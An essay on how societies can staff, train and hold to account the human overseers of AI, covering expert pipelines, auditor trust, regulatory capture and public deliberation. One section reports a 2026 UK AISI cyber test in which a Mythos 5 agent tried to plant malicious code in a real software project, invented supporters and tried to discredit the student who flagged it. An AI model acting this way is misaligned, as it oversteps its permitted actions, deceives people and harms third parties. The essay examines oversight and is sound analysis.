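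Many of these inspectors already work for governments, checking things other than AI in hospitals, banks and care homes. They know the rules of the trade, which is most of what one needs to recognise a wrong decision, but they don't understand how AI systems fail. A central team could give them technical help, much as the NRC's specialists support the two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant. In the EU, an AI Board of national representatives is supposed to spread such expertise between countries. The Board could also spot when inspectors in Lisbon and Warsaw have found the same fault, which would suggest that the provider is to blame rather than either deployer.

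An organisation visited every five years may change its AI system several times a year. Between visits, its own staff would have to notice faults and members of the public would have to complain about them. A regulator also has to know which organisations to visit. The American government knows of every slaughterhouse because none can operate without an inspector, but a bank can start using AI to judge loan applications without any official knowing. The AI Act provides for a public register of high-risk systems. Public bodies have to record their use of such systems there, but private companies that only use them generally don't, so inspectors will have to find many of those companies some other way.

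## Where expert overseers come from

Inspectors and auditors usually learn a trade before they examine other people's work in it. A bank examiner has often worked in a bank, and someone who tests AI models for a government has probably built some. A society that leaves supervision to a few hundred experts may therefore depend on having many more practitioners to recruit from, even after AI takes over much of their work.

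### How large a field 500 overseers need

Suppose a body of N overseers keeps each of them for T years on average. It needs N/T recruits a year to stay the same size. If a share q of the people who become senior practitioners each year are able and willing to join, the field has to produce

N / (T × q)

senior practitioners a year. For example, 500 overseers who stay five years need 100 recruits annually. If one newly senior practitioner in 200 joins (q = 0.5%), the field must produce 20,000 of them a year.

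The value of q is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Share of newly senior practitioners who join (q) | Needed each year if overseers stay 5 years | Needed each year if overseers stay 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.5% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 500 |

American universities award more than 100,000 bachelor's degrees in computing a year. If a fifth of those graduates became senior practitioners about a decade later, the field would produce 20,000 a year, which is just enough at a q of 0.5%.

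A small body needs a large field mainly because such a small share of practitioners want the job and qualify for it. Better pay or looser citizenship rules would raise that share, and keeping people for ten years instead of five would halve the number needed. Even then, a large field helps, because an employer hiring 100 people can be choosy with 20,000 candidates but not with 1,000.

### The missing junior loop

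Catalini and colleagues worry that the field itself will shrink. AI takes over the routine work from which beginners learn, so in time there are fewer experienced people to check the AI. They call this the "missing junior loop". In their model, the stock of experience S changes at the rate

dS/dt = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1 − γ) − d × S,

where E is time spent in education, W is time spent on routine work, and P is time spent practising in simulations. The fidelity σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well an hour of simulation replaces an hour of work. The exponent γ, also between 0 and 1, is the weight of theory in learning the job. Experience wears away at the rate d, and δ is a constant.

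Because the formula multiplies study by practice, more of one only partly makes up for less of the other. In a job with γ = 0.5 and no simulations, if routine work falls to a quarter of its former level, people gain experience half as fast and would have to study four times as much to make up for it. In a more practical job, with γ = 0.25, they would have to study 64 times as much. With no work and no simulations, study adds no experience, and if d is 10% a year, the existing stock halves in about seven years.

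These results follow from the shape of the formula. Catalini and colleagues argue that γ is well below 1 in many high-stakes jobs, but they do not estimate it for any job. The mechanism they describe is still plausible. A junior who works beside an expert learns which facts matter and sees enough unusual cases to get a sense of how things go wrong. For example, a caseworker who has decided 2,000 ordinary claims is more likely to notice an odd one.

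Employers have little reason to prevent the loss. A firm that stops hiring beginners saves their wages immediately, while the resulting shortage of senior staff comes years later and affects every firm in the industry. A firm that keeps training beginners may lose them to a rival that has stopped.

### The codifier's curse

Experts who already have the skill face a different problem. Suppose a senior caseworker corrects an AI draft that misapplies the rules on cerebral palsy. The provider trains the next version on the correction, and that version gets such cases right. The agency paid the caseworker once, but the provider can use the correction in every later case.

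Experts who steer and check AI help to automate their own work, which Catalini and colleagues call the "codifier's curse". In their model, this adds β × V a year to the knowledge available for automation, where V is the time experts spend steering and checking AI, and β is the rate at which software captures what they do. Refusing to take part achieves little, because someone else with similar knowledge will do the work for pay. So experts as a group train their replacements, even though each is acting sensibly.

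This is good for claimants with cerebral palsy. Once a fault stops occurring, nobody needs an expert to catch it, so demand for the skill falls along with its price. The curse harms oversight only if people leave the profession, or never enter it, while other faults remain uncorrected. That could happen, since the remaining faults will tend to be the hardest to recognise.

Independent auditors are also less exposed to the curse than caseworkers. A caseworker's corrections often pass straight through the provider's software, whereas auditors can keep their test questions secret, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Auditors still have to tell a company about the faults they find so that it can fix them.

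### Whether employers are hiring fewer beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could do. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

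Employers caused this decline mostly by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing the ones they had. The decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than as an aid. Both findings fit the missing junior loop, and Catalini and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study as support for it.

But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused them. Trends in more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Controlling for each occupation's share of college graduates also cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 17.9 to 9.1 percentage points. Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of work they do.

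Similar declines have happened without generative AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, applied today's exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. Using official employment records from 21 states, they compared young workers with older ones and exposed industries with the rest. By that measure, employment of young workers in exposed industries has fallen about 16% since 2022, compared with about 15% and 18% in the two earlier recessions. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but apparently have not this time.

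A better test is whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stopped hiring beginners, and two studies disagree on this. Meng and Chen cite work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found slower junior hiring at American firms that had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces and linked the answers to official records. They found that early-career employment in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but by no more at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots than at others.

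The Danish study measures adoption more directly than the American one, which infers it from the skills firms ask for in job adverts. However, the Danish data end in December 2024, before AI agents could do much of a junior's job unaided.

Unemployment and total job postings are poor measures of the supply of overseers. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent American graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. However, a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop counts as employed without learning to read code. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* reports that firms and industries with more AI have not cut their total job postings, but they could keep that total steady while replacing junior posts with senior ones. This may be happening in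 software, where Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) describes a recovery in job listings led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment has fallen by 20%.

Economists at the New York Fed found a relative decline in job postings for occupations exposed to AI. The Miami Herald quotes them as writing that "that divergence began before the release of ChatGPT".

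The supply of overseers depends more on the absolute number of beginners than on how they compare with other groups, but the absolute number is less certain. The payroll data show a fall of 11% in exposed occupations, and the state records show a fall of about 13% in exposed industries. But the number of young people in exposed jobs hardly changed in the national household survey that Meng and Chen also used.

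Even if an 11% fall led to 11% fewer senior practitioners a decade later, a small body could still find its 100 recruits. The field would produce 17,800 senior practitioners a year instead of 20,000, so q would have to rise from 0.5% to 0.56%. If the field shrank by 90%, q would have to rise to 5%, which would be much harder to achieve.

The delay is more worrying than the present numbers. If becoming senior takes ten years, the effect of weak hiring since 2023 will appear in the 2030s, and beginners hired then to make up for it will not be ready until the 2040s. The cause of the weak hiring therefore matters, because employers start hiring beginners again after a recession but may have no reason to if AI does the work.

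### Fewer computing students

Students seem to have noticed the weak job market. Enrolment in computer and information science fell in autumn 2026 by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students, according to provisional figures in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

Fear of AI is probably only part of the reason. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also mentions the cost of college and new limits on federal loans for graduate students. But those pressures apply to every subject, and total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly, so something specific to computing must also be a factor.

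Adding this fall in student numbers to the fall in hiring would count some of the loss twice, because many of the missing students would have applied for the missing jobs. Student numbers in computing have also recovered before. After the dot-com crash, the number of American computing degrees fell from about 59,000 in 2004 to 38,000 in 2009, but by 2021 it had passed 100,000.

The computing figures are most relevant to people who test models and audit developers, and much less so to the doctors, nurses and caseworkers who check AI at work. Enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year colleges in the same autumn, so hospitals are not about to run out of trainees, but enrolment figures don't show whether those trainees get enough practice without AI.

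### Training experts without a large profession

The US Navy has run nuclear reactors at sea since the 1950s without a large profession to recruit from. Many of its reactor officers come straight from university and have never seen a reactor. The Navy selects them for their mathematics and physics, and the admiral in charge of the programme interviews them. They spend about six months in a classroom and another six operating a real reactor at a training site, then finish qualifying on a ship under officers who already run its reactor. Civilian power stations often hire people who have left the Navy, so this small, selective school also supplies trained people to the wider profession.

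Airlines show how far simulators can replace ordinary experience. An American co-pilot generally needs 1,500 hours of flying before joining an airline. Many other countries accept a licence that requires as few as 240 hours of training, mostly in a simulator. The new co-pilot then flies beside an experienced captain. Simulators also let pilots rehearse an engine fire, which most will never face in the air.

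Both examples are evidence against the idea that experts can come only from a mass profession. But reactor officers and pilots are practitioners, and the people who examine them have more experience than any school provides. Officers who have run reactors sit on the boards that examine Navy crews, and the Federal Aviation Administration requires the inspectors who oversee airline flying to be qualified professional pilots. The Navy needs relatively few officers to draw on for each examiner because it can order an officer to join a board, which gives it a high q. A small oversight body therefore needs some practitioners to recruit from, but perhaps hundreds or thousands a year rather than tens of thousands.

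An oversight body could build something like the Navy's training site, where recruits would run AI systems and learn to find faults deliberately planted in them. If it needed 100 new overseers a year and trained each for two years, it would have 200 trainees at any time. At $200,000 a year each, including teaching, they would cost $40 million a year, less than a third of what 500 overseers would cost at $300,000 each.

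Such a school would have a harder job than the Navy's. AI models change much faster than reactors, so instructors would have little time to learn how each one fails. A simulator can reproduce only what its makers understand. After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing admitted that its 737 MAX simulators had not reproduced some flight conditions correctly. The school would also need experienced teachers, so a government would have to open it while enough of them were still available to hire.

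Medicine trains beginners by giving them real work. A trainee radiologist in the United States spends about four years reading scans under supervision, although a senior colleague could read them faster alone. Employers could likewise reserve work for beginners in jobs that AI is taking over, and a small share of the work would be enough to train them.

In one of the 1,000 uses in the imagined country, the organisation has 40 people who know the rules and receives 10,000 drafts a day. If those people stay for 20 years, it needs two recruits a year. With two years of training, it would have four trainees at a time. At 40 minutes a case, each trainee could decide 12 cases a day without AI, or 48 in total. The organisation would therefore set aside less than 0.5% of its cases for training.

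Those 48 decisions could also be used to check the AI. If the organisation picked the cases at random and had the AI draft them as well, it could compare the AI's drafts with decisions the trainees made without seeing them. After seven working days it would have more than the 299 cases needed to detect a fault that affects 1% of drafts. Trainees make mistakes, so a senior colleague would have to settle the disagreements, and the trainees would learn from the corrections.

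Across all 1,000 uses, this would take 4,000 trainees, compared with the 833,000 people who would once have done the work. On these numbers, restoring the junior work that trains experts would cost little. But each organisation would be paying people to do what its software does for almost nothing, so many will not do it unless a law or a professional body requires it, as medical licensing requires residencies.

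### Universities and AI tutors

Oversight bodies can also recruit people who have never worked in industry. Testing a model involves designing experiments and judging weak evidence, which doctoral students learn to do through research. But American universities award only a few thousand doctorates in computing a year, so 100 recruits would be a few per cent of that year's graduates, far more than the 0.5% assumed earlier. Many of those graduates are foreigners, whom some of these bodies can't hire.

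The supply of research students has fallen less than the drop in new enrolments suggests. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports a National Science Foundation survey of American graduate programmes in science, engineering and health. The number of new full-time students fell by about 10% from 2024 to 2025, while the total fell by less than 3%, from 818,100 to 796,300. In autumn 2026, enrolment across all subjects fell by 3.7% for master's degrees and 0.5% for doctorates, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. If the smaller intakes continue, doctorates will fall later.

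Catalini and colleagues place more hope in AI itself, which could generate realistic practice cases and coach each learner. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) suggests that this could compress years of work experience into months. Neither cites a trial in which this happened. The mathematics students whose chatbot guided them instead of giving answers did no worse on their exam, but that result falls far short of learning several times as fast.

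A training program would probably save some time, because it can give reviewers more practice at finding faults than the job does. At ten minutes a case, a reviewer checks about 5,800 cases in 120 working days. If 1% of them are faulty, the reviewer sees 58 faults and may never learn which ones they missed. A training program could make 20% of the cases faulty, or about 1,150 in the same period, and reveal the answer after each case. In lending, where it takes years to learn whether a borrower repays, trainees could review old loans whose outcome the bank already knows.

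The trainees might then flag too many cases when they returned to work where only 1% are faulty. They would also learn only the faults that the program contained. If the program used a model that made the same legal error as the system under review, it would mark the error as correct and trainees would learn it. Using old cases that people decided without AI avoids this problem, but agencies will have fewer recent ones unless they keep some people deciding cases by hand.

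## How people without expertise can hold expert overseers to account

If a society can train and pay enough expert overseers, everyone else may not need to know how to judge AI. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue for this view in *The Sanction of Authority*. They point out that institutions such as banks and benefits offices usually choose the AI systems used on people, often without those people's knowledge. Nobody could assess every system they encounter, so people can sensibly trust or distrust only the whole arrangement of rules, auditors and penalties that determines which systems may operate.

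On this view, the public needs assurance from qualified auditors with the resources to examine AI systems and the authority to enforce their decisions. Companies would document their systems for these auditors rather than for the public, and auditors would treat earlier decisions as precedents, as courts do. Knowles and Richards argue that explaining a system's inner workings to the public can do harm, because it implies that individuals are responsible for checking the system. If this works, people can live "unconcerned and unharmed" without any technical knowledge.

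Someone has to judge the auditors. Knowles and Richards say that power needs checks and balances, and they want members of the public to be able to sue. But they also say that elected politicians know too little about technology to write good laws for it or punish offenders, citing the hearings at which the US Congress questioned Facebook. Politicians who can't judge an AI company will struggle to judge the officials who supervise it. Another body of experts could watch those officials, but then someone has to judge that body. Eventually, people without expertise, such as voters, ministers, judges and jurors, have to do the judging.

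### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in "Epistemic Dependence" (1985) that relying on experts is often more rational than thinking for oneself. A patient who has good reasons to believe that her doctor has good reasons for a diagnosis is justified in accepting it, even if she could never follow the reasoning. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all the work. Similarly, a computer security specialist who leads an audit of an AI company can't verify what a biologist on the team concluded about weapons.

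Hardwig's patient still needs good reasons to trust her doctor, and those reasons are hard to find when two doctors disagree. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, their qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records.

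Suppose two auditors examine the same AI company. One reports that its safeguards are adequate, and the other says that a determined user could get past them. A member of parliament with no technical training has to decide whom to believe.

A novice who hears two auditors disagree about an AI system's safeguards can't assess the technical arguments, but Goldman thought she could learn something from how the debate goes. If one auditor describes a test that the safeguards failed and the other never responds to it, that counts against the second. However, a skilled debater can be wrong, and confidentiality may prevent both auditors from saying in public what they found. Checking qualifications is easier and rules out charlatans, but it will seldom settle a dispute between two accredited auditors.

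Counting the experts on each side can mislead, as Goldman showed with some probability. The strength of an expert's support for a claim is

P(the expert supports it, if it is true) / P(the expert supports it, if it is false).

An expert who is right 80% of the time, whether a claim is true or false, is four times as likely to endorse a true claim as a false one (0.8 / 0.2 = 4). If the expert endorses a claim, a politician who began with no opinion should now be 80% confident in it. If a second expert who is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes agrees, the ratio rises to 16 and her confidence to 94%. But if the second expert simply repeats the first, the ratio stays at 4, and 20 more experts who did the same would not change it. The few hundred people who test frontier AI have often worked at the same organisations and use many of the same tests, so agreement among them is weaker evidence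 than their number suggests.

An outsider can judge the auditors' interests much more easily. The politician can ask who paid each auditor, who owns shares in the company, and who hopes for more work from it. In Gujarat, anyone who knew that the factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors had good reason to doubt the results, even without knowing how to measure soot. But having an interest doesn't prove that an auditor is wrong, and a campaigner may also have a stake in finding danger.

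Goldman's example of checking a track record is an eclipse prediction. A novice can't calculate when an eclipse will happen, but can look at the sky on the predicted day. Similarly, if the critical auditor said last year that another company's filter would fail, and journalists then got past it, the politician has a reason to listen this time.

Track records are little help in judging who is right about rare disasters. Suppose the critical auditor puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% a year and the optimistic one puts it at 0.1%. Five years without a catastrophe would have a 99.5% chance if the optimist is right, but still a 59% chance if the critic is. After those five years, a politician who began by thinking both equally likely to be right should be only 63% confident in the optimist.

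Novices can best use evidence about experts' interests and past performance, but only if someone publishes it. A law requiring every auditor to disclose its clients, its income from each and its earlier conclusions would help a politician more than a course on machine learning would.

### Lippmann and Dewey

Two American writers disagreed in the 1920s about how much a modern public can understand. In *Public Opinion* (1922), the journalist Walter Lippmann argued that people respond to "the pictures in our heads" rather than to the world itself, which is too large and complicated for anyone to know directly. He did not think newspapers could correct these pictures, so he proposed permanent bureaus of experts to collect facts for government officials. The experts would have secure jobs and would not make policy, so they would have less reason to shape the facts to suit a policy.

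Lippmann became more pessimistic in *The Phantom Public* (1925). He rejected the ideal of an "omnicompetent" citizen who has a sound opinion on every public question. He thought most people were bystanders to most issues, but could step in and support one side when the people in charge failed to settle a dispute. He argued that they should choose a side by crude outward signs, such as which side follows agreed rules and which is willing to face an open inquiry, rather than try to judge the substance of the dispute.

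The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis, but in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) he argued that experts cannot work out what people need without hearing from them. "The man who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches," he wrote, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. Dewey feared that experts who lost touch with ordinary people would become a class with private interests. He thought people needed to be able to judge what the experts' findings meant for their common concerns, even if not everyone could carry out an investigation. They could learn to do this, he believed, through better public discussion, especially in local communities. He was vague about which institutions would bring about that discussion.

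Later writers have exaggerated the quarrel between Lippmann and Dewey. The historian Michael Schudson has argued that Lippmann wanted experts to inform elected representatives, not to replace them. Lippmann and Dewey differed mainly over what the public contributes. Lippmann thought it decides which leaders to support when something has gone wrong, and Dewey thought it also supplies knowledge that the experts lack.

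The Horizon scandal supports both Dewey and Lippmann. Sub-postmasters knew where the software was causing them trouble years before an expert confirmed it, as Dewey would have expected. Lippmann's crude signs would have worked too, since a bystander who knew nothing about accounting software could have noticed that the Post Office was resisting an open examination of its records.

### Six ways to build in distrust

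Another approach is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have bad motives. The legal scholar Johann Laux developed this idea for AI in 2023, drawing on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's observation that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust. They hold elections and maintain independent courts because officials might behave badly.

Laux derived six principles from this observation. He had in mind both the people who take part in AI-assisted decisions, such as doctors, and those who check the decisions afterwards. The last column of the table applies the principles to a public AI regulator.

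| Principle | What it means | What an AI regulator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Overseers show that they are competent and that their oversight works | Plant faults in test systems and publish the share that its inspectors find |
| Periodical mandates | Overseers serve limited terms or rotate | Give its head a fixed term and move inspectors between companies |
| Collective decisions | Several people decide together | Have a panel rule on whether a dangerous model may stay on sale |
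| Limited competence of institutions | No single body has all the power | Let a separate body repeat its tests and investigate its mistakes |
| Justiciability and accountability | People can appeal against decisions or go to court | Accept court review of what it does and of what it fails to do |
| Transparency | The public can see how oversight works, in terms that people without training can follow | Publish its findings, reasons and funding, and say where it relied on AI |

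Collective decisions can limit the damage from one bad official. Suppose three officials vote on whether to withdraw a dangerous model, and each honest official votes correctly 80% of the time. If all three are honest, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If one always sides with the company, the panel still decides correctly whenever the other two are both right, which is 64% of the time. If that official decided alone, the company would always win. Laux notes that two people are too few to gain accuracy by pooling opinions, which is a weakness in the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm a biometric match.

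The principles also conflict. Rotating inspectors makes them harder for companies to win over, but they leave just as they have learned how a company works. Taking powers away from the most capable body may hand them to a less capable one. Laux would like several bodies with similar technical skill to check each other, but this would divide a few hundred specialists among more employers. He expects his principles to correct bad incentives more reliably than a lack of skill.

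Most of the measures in the table give people without expertise information they can use. For example, a voter can understand that inspectors found 12 of 20 planted faults this year, down from 16 last year. The regulator would need an outside body to plant the faults, because otherwise its inspectors might get easy ones.

### Capture and concentrated power

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to get the regulation they want. Suppose, for example, that a lenient decision is worth $500 million to one AI company and costs 50 million people $20 each. The public loses $1 billion, twice what the company gains. But the company will spend millions on lawyers and lobbyists to get that decision, while hardly anyone will give up an afternoon to save $20.

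A company can capture its regulators without bribing them, because officials may depend on it for information, hope to work there, or come to see problems as its engineers do. The US Minerals Management Service, which regulated the safety of offshore drilling and collected the government's income from it, had several of these problems. Inspectors general reported in 2008 and 2010 that some of its staff had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that one inspector had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there. After an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people in April 2010, the government split the agency so that different bodies handled safety and revenue. Several AI overseers have a similar double role. The EU's AI Office both enforces the AI Act and promotes AI innovation, and the British ministry that runs the UK AI Security Institute also tries to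 attract AI companies.

In 1991, the regulation scholars Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a remedy they called "tripartism". Public-interest groups would get the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the right to bring cases that the regulator declined to bring. A consumer group or trade union can hire experts, so its members don't have to become experts. Companies might capture these groups too, but Ayres and Braithwaite thought other groups could then compete to replace them. AI companies would object to sharing secrets so widely, and their objection would have some merit where the secrets concern weapons or security.

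A regulator that resists capture can still misuse its power. An agency that can take a model off the market could punish a company for annoying the government, or protect a company that supports the government. AI companies already have similar power over who can use their models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic alone had decided which organisations could use its model Mythos to secure their systems. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, objected that private individuals should not decide the fate of infrastructure that everyone else depends on. The same objection would apply to five officials who could decide without giving reasons.

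Keeping politicians away from a regulator protects it from political pressure but leaves voters with less control. Bringing it closer to elected leaders, as the United States may be doing with its AI testing centre, gives voters an indirect say but also gives those leaders a chance to soften the findings. Court review, fixed terms and published reasons reduce both dangers because they constrain the regulator without letting a minister dictate its conclusions.

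### When the overseer makes the mistake

In July 2026, some AI agents took actions against real people and organisations during a test run by an overseer, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI was measuring how well the agents could carry out cyberattacks on a simulated network. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented people to vouch for it.

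AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and that staff stopped the test within about an hour. They found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions since 25 July, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no evidence that these actions caused harm.

Someone outside the institute had already spotted the attack on the software project. Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, warned its maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent tried to discredit him from a fake account, so it must still have been running when he raised the alarm. Two users argued in detail that Demir was wrong, but he stood by his warning, according to a Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026). He thought he was dealing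 with a human hacker until the institute contacted him.

Demir had no official role, but he had relevant skills and could use them because anyone could read the project's code. The maintainer refused the code. The institute acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding. This is some evidence for distributed skill, although the skill belongs to programmers rather than to the general public.

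The institute investigated itself and, on 4 August, a week after discovering the problem, published a summary and a technical report, which did not name Demir or the project. It admitted that it had deliberately given the agents internet access, had been too slow to reconsider that choice as models improved, and had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran. Some of the tasks also contained errors that made them look impossible to solve as intended.

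On 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reported the institute's experiments on why the model had attacked in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which notes that the institute no longer gives agents internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

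These investigations came from the organisation that ran the test and the company that built the model. They knew the facts best, but they also had reputations to protect. The institute had said in August that it intended to arrange an independent review by METR, but METR does not appear to have published one. METR did agree to investigate a separate set of incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet during other tests. Anthropic said METR would have wide access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. METR (2026) disclosed security problems of its own. Attackers stole one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

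The institute did fairly well by the standards a novice can apply. It described its mistakes within days, which Lippmann would have counted in its favour. But the public still relies on the institute's own account of its conduct, including how its managers decided to allow internet access.

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes in the United States. Congress made it independent of the transport department in 1975 so that it could criticise other agencies freely. After the 737 MAX crashes, the board recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration change how it assesses pilots' likely reactions to failures. An equivalent board for AI could be small, because it would work only after something had gone wrong. It would need the legal power to see the overseer's records and a duty to publish its findings.

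### Whether institutions still need people

All these checks assume that institutions will keep responding to the public. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken that responsiveness. They say that governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's labour and thought to function.

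If AI replaces people, institutions will have less reason to serve them. A state that taxes wages needs citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to give citizens a voice. Losses in one area would also spread to others, because companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use their money to influence politics. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their societies this way, without any AI system seizing power.

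The same argument applies to an AI regulator. A regulator with 300 human examiners needs their cooperation, and any of them can refuse an improper order, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI agents did the examining, a minister who wanted a softer report might only have to change the agents' instructions. This is a reason to keep people in oversight jobs even where AI does the checking better.

This argument is a weak reason to teach everyone to check AI, because it depends on whether institutions need people, and a skill gives people no leverage if nobody needs it.

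One objection is that institutions already respond to many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners produce relatively little, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a healthy democracy. On this view, voting rights and courts keep a state responsive even if it doesn't depend on its citizens' labour.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil, however, and many other oil states have never become one. Researchers disagree about whether oil is to blame. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil wealth tends to make countries less democratic, but a 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no such effect. Pensioners also live among workers whom the state does need. No state has yet been able to do without its people's work, so history can't show what would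 happen if one could. Kulveit and colleagues similarly say that the effect of needing people is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a state that didn't need them. Their worry is a good reason to establish rights to sue, complain and see records while governments still need their citizens.

### What the public has to know

People can hold overseers to account without knowing how a neural network works, but they do need to know that an overseer exists, who pays for it, and what happened after it last found a fault. They also need to know where to complain and to recognise when a decision about them may be wrong.

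Europe's law on AI literacy has a different purpose. Article 4 of the AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff and others who operated AI systems on their behalf had "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The required level depended on people's training and how they used the system. The Act's definition of AI literacy mentions people affected by AI, but Article 4 did not oblige anyone to teach them.

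In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing companies' AI literacy duty under Article 4 of the AI Act with a duty on itself and the member states to encourage companies to promote AI literacy. The amending law that followed, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved Article 4 from ensuring literacy towards encouraging it. The Act still separately requires workplace overseers of high-risk systems to be competent and trained. The change makes little direct difference to a benefits claimant, because Article 4 never entitled her to training, but it may affect her indirectly if her caseworker gets less training.

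The effects of AI literacy teaching are hard to judge, partly because researchers often measure them by asking people to rate themselves, which is a poor test. Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people solve 20 logic problems with ChatGPT's help. On average, participants overestimated their scores by about four problems, and those who scored higher on AI literacy judged their own performance less accurately. The study did not test teaching, but it suggests that familiarity with AI can raise people's confidence more than their ability to judge their own performance.

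The evidence is better for teaching people to judge sources. Sam Wineburg and colleagues tested six lessons with 499 American high-school students on "lateral reading", which means leaving a website to find out who is behind it, as professional fact-checkers do. Students who took the lessons improved more than those in ordinary classes. Lateral reading is close to what Goldman's novice has to do, since it involves looking up a source's interests and reputation instead of evaluating its technical claims.

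Shorter lessons have had mixed results. In a 2020 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues, a list of tips helped Americans tell false headlines from mainstream news, but the effect faded over the following weeks. The tips had no measurable effect in a largely rural part of northern India. Schools could therefore probably teach most pupils to investigate an overseer's independence, but pupils would need practice to retain the skill.

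### Questions that experts can't settle

Some disagreements about AI have no technical answer. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a day, of which 9,000 are valid. Its AI system has two settings. The strict one wrongly refuses 180 valid claims and wrongly approves 50 invalid ones. The lenient one wrongly refuses 45 and wrongly approves 200. Experts can measure these errors and may find a system that reduces both. But if the agency has to choose between these two settings, it must decide whether sparing 135 people a wrongful refusal is worth 150 more wrongful payments, and statistical expertise does not make someone better qualified to decide that.

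Citizens' assemblies are one way to put such questions to the public. Organisers choose members by lottery so that they roughly resemble the population. Members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the issue over several days or weekends, and make recommendations. Only the members need to learn about the issue in depth, rather than the whole country.

In 2019, two British citizens' juries, each with 18 people, considered whether an AI system should be more accurate or better able to explain its decisions. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. They cared more about explanations when a system screened job applicants or helped to decide how to deal with offenders. A regulator could use these sensible distinctions to decide what to demand of each kind of system.

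Someone still has to judge which experts should brief an assembly's members, and an organiser could steer the result through that choice. Letting opposing groups each nominate speakers reduces this risk, as does letting members ask for more speakers. People who accept an invitation to spend several weekends on AI may also be unusual in ways that a lottery can't correct.

The larger problem is that citizens' assemblies lack the authority to enact what they recommend. In Ireland, 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and about 66% of voters then approved the constitutional change in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens spent months drafting climate proposals that President Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". He rejected some, and the government and parliament weakened others. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of about 3 out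 of 10.

Technical and value questions are also harder to separate than the benefits example suggests. When a regulator decides how much evidence of danger justifies stopping a new model, it has to weigh uncertain test results against the consequences of being wrong. Assemblies take months to organise, while companies may release a model every few weeks, so citizens could not decide each case. But they could set the standard in advance, for instance by deciding how large a risk of a serious accident the country should accept in return for a useful system. Officials would then apply the standard and publish their reasons, so citizens could check whether they had followed it.
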